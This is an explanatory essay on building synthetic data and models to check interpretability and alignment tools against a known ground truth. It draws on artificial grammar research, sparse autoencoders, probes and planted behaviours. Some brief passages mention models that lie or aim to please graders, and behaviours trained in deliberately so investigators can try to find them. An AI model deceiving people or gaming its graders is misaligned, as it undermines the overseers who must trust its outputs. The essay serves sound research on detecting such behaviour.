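# Designing synthetic training worlds to test interpretability and alignment tools

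## What a synthetic training world is and why tools need one

A synthetic training world is an artificial data source or an artificially prepared model. Its makers know its relevant structure because they built it. Researchers use these worlds to test tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, and for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Psychologists have used a similar method since the 1960s, teaching people invented grammars and languages to find out what they learn from examples alone.

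An interpretability tool takes a trained network and returns a claim about it, such as that this part of the network represents the colour red, or that this model aims to please whoever is grading it. If the model learned from ordinary text, nobody can look up whether the claim is right, because an automatic procedure set the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, and no one wrote down what they mean. Even a plausible claim that a second tool supports may be wrong, since the two tools may share a fault. In a synthetic world, the designer can compare the claim with the ground truth, which the world's construction fixes.

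### Networks and the tools that read them

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next symbol in a sequence. The network computes a probability for every symbol that might come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the symbol that did. After "the capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of its probability on "Paris". Training does not specify which regularity the network should use to make this prediction. The network might have stored something about France or only the wording of a common phrase, and the prediction would be the same either way.

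The network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and output. The word "bank" produces different activations in "river bank" and "bank loan". Part of the difference encodes what the network has computed about the word's meaning, but no person can read it directly.

A probe is the simplest way to read a network's activations. The researcher collects the activations for "bank" in a thousand sentences, labels each sentence as river or money, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier also does well on new sentences, the activations contain the distinction. This doesn't show whether the network uses the distinction, and the researcher had to think of it before looking for it.

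Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do without the labels. They rest on the idea that a network represents each property, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, and that it packs in more features than the space has dimensions, so that the directions overlap. The name for this overlap is superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a suite of artificial data for testing SAEs, gives superposition as the motive for the whole technique: it is efficient for the network and makes the raw activations hard to interpret. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation list x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned stock:

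x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the directions, the f's are their strengths, and nearly all the f's are zero for any given input. Most designs also add a constant term. In the "bank" sentences, one direction might be active for sentences about rivers and another for sentences about loans. The researcher then names each direction by reading the texts that activate it.

The usual measure of an SAE's success is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on artificial activations whose true features were known. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On a natural model, researchers could mistake such SAEs for fairly good ones, because they can measure explained variance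 but have no list of true features to check against. Benchmarks that rank SAEs have the same problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that a benchmark score can be checked against an SAE's real quality only on synthetic models.

Other tools look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that carry out a given computation. In a network that checks whether brackets balance, the circuit might consist of one part that adds one at every opening bracket and subtracts one at every closing bracket, and another that tests whether the total is back to zero. Researchers search for circuits largely by switching parts off and seeing what stops working. This can mislead them when two parts do the same job, because the network still works when only one is switched off.

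Alignment tools are meant to answer larger questions, such as whether a model is lying or what it is trying to achieve, and they often rely on the tools above. The forum post *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* lists three requirements for catching a lying model from its activations: a tool that breaks activations into interpretable pieces, laboratories willing to adopt it, and proof that it finds the intended behaviour. The post addresses the third requirement by training small models on simple, fully specified tasks. Other researchers deliberately train a habit or an aim into a model, called a planted behaviour, and test whether an investigator can discover it.

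### The artificial grammar experiment

Psychologists had faced this difficulty in studying how people learn. Reber, Batterink and colleagues recount in *Implicit Learning* that in the early 1960s, Noam Chomsky and George Miller were describing human language with formal grammars so intricate that it was hard to see how a newborn could acquire one. One answer was that children are born with a universal grammar rather than learning it. Arthur Reber, a graduate student at Brown University who knew Miller, instead made a laboratory version of the learning problem, which he published in 1967 as "Implicit learning of artificial grammars".

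An artificial grammar is a small invented set of rules that decides which strings of symbols are allowed. Reber's was a finite-state grammar, which can be pictured as a map of numbered stations joined by one-way arrows, each labelled with a letter. Any route from the entrance to the exit spells out an allowed string. Schiff and Katan (2014), in *Does complexity matter?*, trace one route through their drawing of the map. A V leads from the entrance to a station with a loop, which can add an X and return to the same station. A second V leads to another station, and an S leads from there to the exit. VXVS is therefore grammatical, but VXVV is not, because the station after the second V has arrows for P and S but not V.

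Participants in the experiment first memorise a set of strings without being told that the strings follow rules. The experimenter then reveals that there were rules, without explaining them, and asks the participants to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. Reber's participants did better than chance but could not say what the rules were. He concluded that they had learned the grammar without realising it. Critics answered that the participants might only have remembered which two- and three-letter fragments came up often (a string's "chunk strength" measures this), and the dispute continues.

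The effect is real but not large. Schiff and Katan gathered 56 experiments from 38 publications, covering ten different grammars, and found average accuracies between 47% and 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Part of that spread comes from the worlds, here the grammars, rather than the learners. They scored each grammar's complexity by how fast the number of possible strings grows with their length, and accuracy fell as complexity rose (a correlation of about −0.32 in their weighted analysis). Children also did worse than adults, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for complexity. The p-value only moved from 0.05 to 0.12, so age may still matter, but the change shows how easily an effect of the grammar can be mistaken for an effect of the learner.

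### Two minutes of nonsense syllables

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant has to find the boundaries some other way. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (*Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, 1996) asked whether syllable statistics could be enough. They built a language of four words, tupiro, golabu, bidaku and padoti, and had a speech synthesiser read 45 copies of each in random order, never the same word twice in a row. This produced two minutes of monotone speech with no pauses or stress.

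The only cue to the word boundaries was transitional probability, the chance that one syllable follows another:

P(next | current) = (times "current" comes directly before "next") ÷ (times "current" occurs)

Inside a word, this probability is 1.0, because *da* always follows *bi*. At the end of a word it drops to 0.33, because any of the three other words may come after *ku*. A learner who tracks these probabilities can put a boundary wherever they drop.

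The experimenters measured listening time because infants cannot sort strings into piles. A test string played repeatedly from one side of the room until the infant looked away. In the first experiment, 24 infants heard words from the stream and "nonwords", which were the same syllables in orders that had never occurred. They listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the nonwords, as expected if the words had already become familiar. Half the infants learned a different language in which the test strings swapped roles, so a liking for the sound of *tupiro* could not explain the result.

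That experiment shows only that infants notice syllable pairs they have never heard before. The second, harder experiment played another 24 infants words and "part-words", made from the last syllable of one word and the first two of the next. Part-words had also occurred in the stream, and differed from words only in the drop in transition probability to 0.33 between their first two syllables. The infants again listened longer to the less familiar kind, averaging 7.60 seconds for part-words and 6.77 for words. These differences are under a second, with p-values just below 0.05, and would be weak evidence if later work had not supported them.

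The design also left open another explanation. Each word occurred about three times as often as any part-word, so the infants could have relied on how often they had heard the whole string and ignored transitional probability. Two years later, in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, the same three researchers matched the frequencies of the words and part-words but kept the transitional probabilities different, and the infants still told them apart. In *Statistical learning*, Aslin and Saffran (2025) accept that learners can also use plain frequency. They add that an infinite number of statistics could describe any such stream, and that how learners settle on the useful ones is still a hard question.

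### The same problem with a network as the learner

In grammar-learning experiments with people or neural networks, the experimenter knows the rule and has to infer what the learner acquired. Reber knew the whole grammar, but his only evidence of what participants had learned was their yes-or-no judgements. Someone who trains a network on strings from a known grammar and looks only at its predictions is in much the same position.

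The two fields met as early as 1988, when Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a small network to predict the next letter in strings from a finite-state grammar (*Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*). At each step the network combined the current letter with its own activations from the step before, which were its only memory. It needed this memory because the current letter alone does not always determine what may come next. In the version of the grammar on Willamette University's teaching page *Reber Grammar*, for example, every string opens with B, and an S may follow a T that comes straight after the B, but not a T that comes after a P. With training, the network could become a perfect recogniser of its grammar. When the researchers grouped its activations by similarity, they found information about the whole path through the grammar, as far as the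 path mattered for prediction.

Since then, the exchange between psychology and machine learning has gone both ways. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* compared networks with 56 people on four grammars, but the people saw each string turn green or red after they judged it, so the task was quite unlike Reber's silent memorising. *SymSeqBench* (2025) provides one framework for generating rule-based sequences for both human experiments and machine benchmarks. Jumelet and Zuidema moved closer to real language in *Transparency at the Source* (2023). They derived a very large probabilistic grammar from natural text, used it to generate artificial text, and trained language models on the result. Because they knew the exact probability of everything the grammar could produce, they could calculate the best prediction score any model could reach,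 which is unknown for natural text, and measure how far each model fell short of it.

The parallel does not extend to studying the learner's insides. Aslin and Saffran point out that ethics rules out invasive work on human infants, and that it is very difficult to tell from non-invasive brain recordings which part of the brain causes what. The closest equivalent to switching off part of a person's brain is an injury. Reber and colleagues describe patients with severe memory loss from medial temporal lobe damage who learned artificial grammars as well as healthy people did. This is strong evidence that the learning does not depend on the damaged region, but the experimenters did not choose which region was damaged.

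An experimenter can inspect every activation in a network and see the effect of changing it. For example, a researcher can take part of the activations at a T that follows a P, copy them into the network at a T that follows the opening B, and see whether the network stops predicting an S. If it does, those activations carry the memory. The researcher can also run the same network on the same string a thousand times, making a different change each time. But this access does not guarantee understanding, since the SAEs that missed more than nine tenths of the true features had access to every activation.

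### The parts of a world

The infant study is small enough to show what a designer has to decide. Its generator, the process that produces the data, put four words in random order. Its tests compared words first with nonwords and then with part-words. The switch to part-words ruled out a shortcut, a simpler regularity that gives the right answers without the intended rule. The second language, with the roles swapped, was a control. The ground truth was a table of transitional probabilities, which describes the stream, not the infants.

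When the learner is a network, the designer can build known facts into it as well as into the data. One way is to build the network around a circuit chosen in advance. Another is to skip the network and generate the activations directly. *SynthSAEBench* does this with a standard model that has 16,384 feature directions, all known. For alignment tools, the known fact is usually a planted behaviour. Each of these methods makes the answer easier to check but makes the test less like the models people want to understand. This raises the question of carry-over, which is whether a finding from the synthetic world also holds for natural data and the models trained on it. The same question applies to the infant study, because its two minutes of speech lacked the pauses, stress and thousands of words found in real speech.

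## The generator: grammars and hidden-state processes that produce the data

Designers who test tools on networks usually need a richer source of data than the infant study's four words in random order, and the source they choose determines what they can calculate. They can calculate the correct probability of every next symbol with some generators, but with others they know exactly what they changed in a text and not how predictable the text is.

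### Finite-state grammars

Reber's map of stations and arrows determines only which strings are grammatical. If the designer also gives each arrow a probability, so that the probabilities on the arrows leaving each station add up to 1, the map becomes a random process that can produce as much text as is needed to train a network.

Suppose no station has two outgoing arrows with the same letter. Anyone who has read the string so far then knows which station the process has reached, and the probabilities on that station's arrows are the best possible prediction of the next letter. The designer can also count the grammatical strings of any length. Let M be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the number of arrows from station i to station j. Multiplying n copies of M gives the number of n-letter routes between every pair of stations, including from the entrance to the exit. Schiff and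 Katan's complexity scores are based on this count.

These grammars are limited by their memory. A grammar with ten states can distinguish at most ten situations, so it cannot check whether brackets balance when they can be nested to any depth.

### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model also moves between states and emits a symbol at each step, but the symbols need not reveal the state, because different state sequences can produce the same string. An optimal predictor keeps a probability for each state and updates it after every symbol. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

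Two states are enough to show how it works:

- In state A, the process emits 1 and moves to A or B with probability 1/2 each.
- In state B, it emits 1 and stays, or emits 0 and moves to A, with probability 1/2 each.

Only B can emit a 0, and a 0 always leads to A, so an observer who sees a 0 knows that the process is now in A. A 1 is less informative. Let b be the observer's current belief that the state is B, and suppose that a 1 comes next. The process could have reached A only from A, and could have reached B from either state:

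P(1, now in A) = (1 − b)/2

P(1, now in B) = (1 − b)/2 + b/2 = 1/2

By Bayes' rule, the new belief in B is the second quantity divided by the sum of the two:

new b = (1/2) ÷ (1 − b/2) = 1/(2 − b)

Just after a 0, b is 0. Successive 1s raise it to 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. In general, b is n/(n+1) after n ones, because one more 1 changes b to 1/(2 − b), which equals (n+1)/(n+2). The process can emit a 0 only from B, and does so half the time, so P(next = 0) is b/2, or n/(2(n+1)).

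| Ones since the last 0 | Belief in B | P(next = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

The process has two states, but a perfect predictor needs infinitely many belief states. The process's grammar is trivial, since it only forbids two zeros in a row. A network could fully learn that rule without learning any of the counting that perfect prediction requires.

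The designer can calculate how much counting improves prediction. When each row of the table is weighted by how often it occurs, the correct predictions have an average uncertainty of about 0.678 bits per symbol, and no predictor can do better in the long run. A crude predictor that looks only at the previous symbol would give 0 a probability of zero after a 0 and 1/3 after any 1. It would score about 0.689 bits, less than 2% worse. A network's average score is therefore very weak evidence of whether it tracks beliefs in this world. Its prediction after a 0 followed by a single 1 is much better evidence, because the correct probability of a 0 is then 1/4, while the crude predictor gives 1/3. Whether trained networks represent such beliefs in their activations is a separate, empirical question.

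### Context-free grammars

To get unlimited nesting, designers use a context-free grammar, which builds strings by rewriting symbols instead of moving between states. In a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), each rewriting rule has a probability. For example, a grammar might have one rewritable symbol, S, which becomes "a S b" with probability 1/3 and "a b" with probability 2/3. This grammar produces ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. After the first b, a predictor that has counted the a's can predict the rest of the string with certainty.

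The exact next-symbol probability comes from dividing one prefix probability by another:

P(next symbol | string so far) = P(string so far + next symbol) ÷ P(string so far)

Each P on the right is the total probability of all complete strings that begin that way. In the small grammar, strings beginning "aa" have a total probability of 1/3 and strings beginning "aab" have 2/9, so the probability of a b after "aa" is 2/3. In a large grammar, the same words can have many parses, and the sum must include them all. Stolcke published an efficient method for computing this sum in 1995.

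Context-free grammars cannot generate some constructions found in natural languages. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) gives an example from Swiss German, with the word order "We Hans the house helped paint". Hans goes with "helped" and the house goes with "paint", so the two links cross, which they would not do in English. Testing networks on such constructions requires a richer type of grammar that allows crossing. The paper uses one with five yes-or-no settings for word order, which produce 32 languages with the same words. It trains networks with an added stack, a memory suited to nesting, on sentences of three to eight words and tests them on longer ones. These networks struggled with the crossing constructions.

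### A grammar taken from books

Small hand-written grammars have far fewer words and rules than natural language. To narrow that gap, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) used an algorithm to derive a grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. A plain PCFG in which one rule joins any noun phrase to any verb phrase cannot express that dogs bark more often than cats do. The algorithm therefore split the grammatical categories into narrower ones and undid any split that did not make the book sentences considerably more probable. Five rounds increased the number of categories from 96 to 718. The finished grammar had 2.5 million rules and 54,497 different words, and the researchers used it to generate 7.5 million training sentences.

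They scored models by perplexity, which for N words is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(word | words before it))

A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. The lowest reachable perplexity, calculated from the grammar's probabilities, was 183.1. A small network with the GPT-2 architecture scored 192.8, about 5% above that minimum. The researchers also derived a formula for the lowest perplexity on the other common training task, in which the model fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides. That minimum was 63.9, and their best network scored 71.1.

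The floor of 183.1 comes from a sample of only 1,100 words, because the program that calculated it was very slow with such a large grammar. Each probability follows from the grammar, but the average is an estimate. The project also showed how easily a designer can spoil an exact floor. Jumelet and Zuidema kept duplicate sentences, and did not adjust the mix of sentence lengths to match the books, because either change would have pulled the data away from the grammar's true distribution. (Their limit of 6 to 25 words per sentence is a filter of the same kind.)

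The generated text was still less natural than its source. The same GPT-2 design reached a perplexity of 115.0 when trained on the original book sentences, even with only a fifteenth as many sentences, which suggests that the grammar had lost many of the cues that make real sentences predictable. The loss also affected what probes found inside the networks. Probes for parts of speech worked about equally well from the third layer to the last, whereas in BERT, which was trained on natural text, the upper layers seem to hold more about the meaning of the sentence. A finding about where these networks store grammar could therefore fail to hold for models trained on natural text.

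### Natural text altered by rule

Another approach is to start with natural text and change it in one known way. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, did this to test a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. They altered an English corpus in more than a dozen ways and trained GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. In the subtlest ones, a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural appeared four words, or four tokens, after the verb. (Tokens are the pieces into which a model's input is cut, and may be shorter than words.)

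Each family of languages had a control. The control for the displaced markers also replaced English verb endings with markers but put them right after the verb, so only the position differed. The reversed languages contained a special symbol at a random point, which makes any text harder to predict, so their control contained the symbol at a random point too.

Compared with the shuffled languages, English had the lowest perplexity throughout training, and random shuffles had the highest. Reordering within windows of three tokens raised perplexity less than reordering within windows of ten. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the displaced markers made only a small difference to overall perplexity. The models predicted the markers themselves best when they came right after the verb. Swapping activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects made it possible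 to trace where the network carried the subject's number. The route was the same in all three marker languages, but the control model had learned it sooner.

In worlds made by altering English text, nobody knows the true probability of the next word, because nobody knows it for English. But if the alteration is reversible, the lowest possible perplexity is exactly the same for the altered language as for English, because a model can undo the alteration and then apply the best model of English. Any persistent gap in perplexity therefore comes from the learner. Random shuffling isn't reversible. Choosing at random among the 120 possible orders of five different words adds uncertainty that no learner can remove.

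Bowers (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, objected that the models learned several of the impossible languages easily, and that the hardest was the random shuffle. He is right that the random shuffle is poor evidence, since its lowest achievable loss is higher for any learner. But the fixed shuffles are reversible, and the models still did worse on them than on English. The results suggest that the models learn English more easily than some scrambled versions of it, but hardly more easily than reversed English.

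Another objection is that the impossible rule in the marker languages involves both counting and distance, while the control rule involves neither. Hunter replied in 2025 that the study does not compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. A fairer control would also separate the marker from the verb, but by a phrase instead of a fixed number of words. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2025) reports that Hunter proposed artificial languages with non-adjacent rules of this kind.

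### Realism against control

An altered corpus keeps the topics, word frequencies and odd constructions of real text, which also make its results harder to interpret. El-Naggar and colleagues point out that when a model struggles with altered English, so many features of the input have changed together that it is difficult to tell which one is responsible. For example, moving a word by rule may break an idiom, separate an adjective from its noun and lengthen a dependency all at once. The alteration can also leave errors in the text, especially if it relies on an automatic parser.

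A designer who writes the grammar from scratch can change the order of adjective and noun while keeping everything else fixed. But they must also choose everything that natural text would have supplied, including which verbs go with which nouns. In El-Naggar and colleagues' 2026 study, a program filled sentence templates with random words of the right category. Because the words' meanings give no clues to the syntax, this method is useful for isolating syntax but poorly suited to studying how syntax and meaning interact.

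In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) combined the two methods. They took sentences from a natural English corpus of 100 million words, reduced them to who did what to whom, and expressed the same meanings in 96 grammars. In one of these languages, "John's destruction of the city shocked everyone" becomes "Johnge destroying cityob shocks everyoneca", where the endings mark grammatical roles. The languages share their meanings and word stems, so differences between models trained on them are easier to trace to grammar. The languages are still less realistic than natural ones, because the procedure first removes adjectives and auxiliary verbs.

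Control usually matters more at first when testing an interpretability tool, because the reason for a failure is relatively easy to find when the designer knows the correct prediction at every position. An altered corpus is a better second test, since the tool has to find a known change among thousands of unknown regularities.

### Vocabulary and word frequency

After choosing a type of generator, designers still have to choose its settings, the most obvious of which is vocabulary. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) used only 72 words, so its networks saw each word very often and were unlikely to fail because a word was unfamiliar. Even a small vocabulary can reveal which words belong to the same category if their ID numbers are neighbours, so *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026)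 shuffled the numbers for each network.

The rule should also use the same units as the network's input. GPT-2 cuts "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so a marker placed four words after a verb may come five or six tokens after it. Kallini and colleagues' models learned to count tokens better than words. The simplest way to study a rule about words is to make each word a single token.

The designer must also choose how often each word appears. In natural text, a few words are very common and most are rare. This pattern is usually described by Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the word with rank r is proportional to 1/(r + β)^α, where α and β are constants fitted to the text. Jumelet and Zuidema found nearly the same constants in their generated text as in the books. A designer can instead make all words in a category equally common, which simplifies the calculations and gives the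 network equal training on each. Skewed frequencies are more realistic, and may matter to human learners as well, but they make it hard to tell whether a network has failed to learn a rule or has just not seen a word often enough.

### Adjacent and distant dependencies

Every dependency in the infant study was between neighbouring syllables. Natural languages also have many longer links, as in "is working", where "is" predicts "-ing" whatever the verb. In *Variability and Detection of Invariant Structure*, Gómez (2002) tested when people notice such links. Adults and 18-month-old infants heard strings of three nonsense words, such as *pel kicey jic*, from one of two languages. In one language, strings that began with *pel* always ended with *rud*, and in the other they always ended with *jic*. Any middle word could appear between any pair, so the languages could not be told apart from neighbouring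 words alone.

Gómez varied the number of middle words. A listener who hears *pel* can guess the next word half the time when there are two middle words, but only 1 time in 24 when there are 24. The first word always predicted the last, but both adults and infants learned this link only when adjacent words were least predictable. A review, *Non-adjacent Dependency Learning in Humans and Other Animals*, explains that with few middle words, people seemed to try to learn the uninformative links between adjacent words instead.

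In *Reduction of Uncertainty in Human Sequential Learning* (2003), Onnis, Christiansen and colleagues, including Gómez, repeated the experiment with 60 students and added a condition with only one middle word. Every student heard 432 strings, so each pair of outer words came up equally often in every condition. Performance was close to perfect with one middle word, poor with two, and good again with 24. The improvement from 2 to 24 was more gradual than Gómez had found, with no significant difference between 12 and 24. When another 60 students read the strings instead of hearing them, the number of middle words made no significant difference.

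As *Gleaning Structure from Sound* notes, the correct strings in Gómez's test had already occurred in training, so people could have recognised them whole without knowing the rule. Onnis and colleagues answer that people would then have done better on strings they had heard more often, but they did worse. They did badly with two middle words, when they heard six strings 72 times each, and well with 24, when they heard 72 strings six times each. This answer is persuasive for 24 middle words, but less so for one, where people had only three strings to remember.

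Later research weakened the original "only when" claim. The review describes experiments in which at least some people learned adjacent and distant dependencies together. Distance is still a setting that can make a rule much harder to learn, as Pacton and Perruchet (2008) note in *An attention based associative account of adjacent and nonadjacent dependency learning*, and its effect depends on what the designer puts between the dependent elements.

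### Diversity and complexity

Qin and colleagues found something similar in networks, though the variety that mattered was in sentence structure. They trained small transformers, the networks behind current language models, to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, as English does. All the training questions fitted both rules. They then tested the networks on statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule moves the wrong verb. A network scores 100% on this test if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule.

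The networks also practised copying statements unchanged, and the researchers varied the complexity of these statements through centre-embedding, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when the copied statements contained no centre-embedding, but the networks strongly favoured it when every copied statement did. Copying gave the networks no examples of how to form questions, so a designer who adds such data for variety may unintentionally change the rule a network learns for another task.

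When about 10% of the copied statements were of the simpler kind, some networks settled on one rule and some on the other, and many kept switching between the two during training. These networks differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. All of them got every question right on data like their training data.

Diversity, which the researchers defined as the number of different syntax trees in the data, decided whether a network followed a general rule at all. They kept 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements in each training set, and changed only the number of trees among the statements:

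| Different syntax trees | Typical outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training; the network memorises particular structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable training; results differ between seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable training; the network commits to the hierarchical rule |

The memorising networks applied the hierarchical rule to sentence structures they had seen but failed on new ones. The same three outcomes appeared with data that favoured the linear rule, so diversity makes networks more likely to learn a general rule, and complexity determines which rule they learn.

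A little variety misled both human and network learners, while a lot led them to the general pattern. The students' near-perfect scores with a single middle word may even be the human version of memorising, since the test gave them no new middle words. I would not take the comparison further, because one study varied a word in a fixed frame and the other varied whole sentence structures.

Someone who tests a tool on a single network trained on an intermediate mixture, and assumes the network learned the intended rule, may mark a correct tool as wrong. It is safer to train many networks and check each one's rule on separate examples. The exact thresholds of 5 and 50 trees are specific to this setup, which has 72 words and networks of a few layers. Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger models or models trained on many tasks.

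### The order in which networks learn

When the designer stops training also matters. Wang and colleagues built a grammar to test whether transformers learn broad or narrow patterns first. Its sentences have words from four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order, and each category has 40 words. N, P and Q are each split into halves that match across categories, so a word from the first half of P is always followed by one from the first half of Q. P and Q are split again into groups of ten. An unrelated word at the start or end of each sentence keeps the network from relying on fixed positions.

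The networks learned the broad categories first. In one training run, the four main categories were in place by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the groups of ten by step 134,000. The order was the same in the average over 100 networks with different seeds and in further networks trained on six rearrangements of the categories. Early in training, a network's 40 most probable continuations after a P word were exactly the 40 Q words, but the ten correct ones were scattered among the other thirty, so some combinations that never occurred in the data got a higher probability than ones that did.

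The sizes of the grammar's categories may partly explain this. There are 170 words, so a blind guess has a loss of about 7.4 bits. Knowing that the next word is a Q reduces this to 5.3, knowing the half reduces it to 4.3, and knowing the group of ten reduces it to 3.3, the minimum. The broadest distinction reduces the loss most, and every training sentence provides evidence for it. A grammar with a different balance of categories might lead to a different learning order, and these networks were tiny, with one layer and four numbers to represent each word. Even so, a tool that reports a single undivided Q category would be correct at step 24,000 but wrong at step 134,000, although the generator is the same.

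## Test items that separate a rule from its shortcuts

Qin and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance, so they could write test sentences that separated the linear rule from the hierarchical one. Psychologists who worked with Reber's letter strings didn't know the candidate rules in advance, and they took decades to discover how many ways people could do well on a grammar test without knowing the grammar.

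### Whole strings or fragments

In 1978, Brooks suggested that people who sorted new strings correctly might be accepting any string that looked enough like one they remembered, without knowing the grammar. Vokey and Brooks tested this idea in *The salience of item knowledge in learning artificial grammars* (1992), with test strings whose resemblance to a particular training string was independent of whether they were grammatical. People accepted grammatical strings more often than ungrammatical ones, and similar strings more often than dissimilar ones, so both properties seemed to matter.

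A rival explanation was that people remember fragments. In *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) had 50 students study grammatical strings and then mark the part of each test string that made it right or wrong. The rules the students reported this way predicted their judgements with no significant remainder. The researchers called each student's set of rules a "correlated grammar". Many of the rules were only partly valid, but they were good enough to produce the modest scores typical of these experiments.

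In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) tested how well people could recognize grammatical strings after studying only letter pairs. Fifty-nine students studied 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes. Another 30 studied a list of 51 separate letter pairs, each about as common on the list as in the 20 strings. Both groups then judged the same 50 test strings, twice each. The students who had studied whole strings averaged about 62% correct, and those who had studied pairs averaged 57.2%. But eight of the test strings were ungrammatical because of their first letter, and nobody could learn from isolated pairs which letters can start a string. Without those eight, the averages were 59.3% for whole strings and 61.0% for pairs.

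Nobody can learn a whole grammar from a list of pairs, so a score of about 60% on this test is no evidence that someone has learned one. The result doesn't prove that the first group relied on pairs, because the experimenters had effectively explained the shortcut to the pair group. They told them that half the test strings contained only pairs from their list and the other half contained new combinations. The more damaging finding is that the test, which Perruchet and Pacteau had taken from Dulany and colleagues, had only one ungrammatical string, VRRRM, that began with a permissible letter and contained only permissible pairs. Someone who knew all the permissible first letters and pairs, but nothing else, would have judged the other 49 strings correctly.

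For their second experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau wrote better items. Alongside 24 grammatical strings, they used 24 strings with an illegal pair, such as VXX, and 24 with a legal pair in the wrong place, such as MVX. They scored the answers with a difference:

D = (% of ungrammatical strings rejected) − (% of grammatical strings rejected)

Someone who guesses gets a D of about zero, however many strings they reject. Students who had studied grammatical strings scored 19.6 on the illegal pairs but only 7.0 on the misplaced ones, which was still reliably higher than the score of students who had studied random strings. Most of the 7.0 came from strings with the misplaced pair at the beginning, where D was 14.0, compared with 5.5 elsewhere. So the students knew a lot about which pairs were legal and a little about where those pairs belonged.

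Robert Mathews objected that fragment knowledge is itself abstract, since a rule such as "a string may begin with CVC" covers many different strings. Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, answered that people may know fragments only because they never joined the letters into a whole, in which case they have not abstracted anything. A test designer doesn't need to settle this argument, but does need to check that the rule and the fragments sometimes give different answers. In some grammars they never do. If all the arrows with the same letter lead to the same station, then a list of legal pairs, first letters and last letters completely describes the grammar, and no test string can separate the rule from the fragments. This is true of the two-state process that never emits two zeros in a row, because its only restriction is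 on a pair.

### Chunk strength

To compare strings that contain familiar fragments to different degrees, researchers use chunk strength. It is the average number of times that the string's two- and three-letter chunks occurred in training:

chunk strength = (sum of the training counts of the string's chunks) ÷ (number of chunks in the string)

For a small example using only pairs of adjacent letters, suppose the training strings are MSSVS, MSVRX, MVRX, VXSVS and VXRR. The pair SV occurs three times. MS, VS, VR, RX and VX each occur twice, and SS, MV, XS, XR and RR each occur once.

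The grammar allows the new string VXSV, whose pairs VX, XS and SV have counts of 2, 1 and 3. Its chunk strength is 6 ÷ 3 = 2.0. The grammar forbids VXX, whose pairs have counts of 2 and 0, for a chunk strength of 1.0. A learner who knows the grammar and a learner who prefers the string with the higher chunk strength both choose VXSV, so we cannot use this comparison to distinguish them.

The grammatical string MVRXR has pair counts of 1, 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The ungrammatical string MSVV has pair counts of 2, 3 and 0, which average 1.67. A learner who goes by the average pair count therefore prefers the ungrammatical string, and only a learner who knows the rule gets the item right.

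This result depends on counting only pairs. If the designer also counts three-letter chunks, as the full definition requires, MVRXR scores 9 ÷ 7, or 1.29, and MSVV scores 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2. The grammatical string now scores higher, so the rule and the shortcut agree again. An item that separates the rule from one version of a shortcut may not separate it from a similar version, so the designer has to define the shortcut exactly before choosing the items.

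Chunk strength also changed how researchers interpreted Vokey and Brooks's result. A string that differs from a training string by one letter keeps most of that string's chunks, so strings that are similar as wholes usually have high chunk strength. Knowlton and Squire (1994) showed that the similar strings in such experiments did have high chunk strength. When they matched similar and dissimilar strings on chunk strength, the effect of similarity disappeared.

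### Crossing the rule with the shortcut

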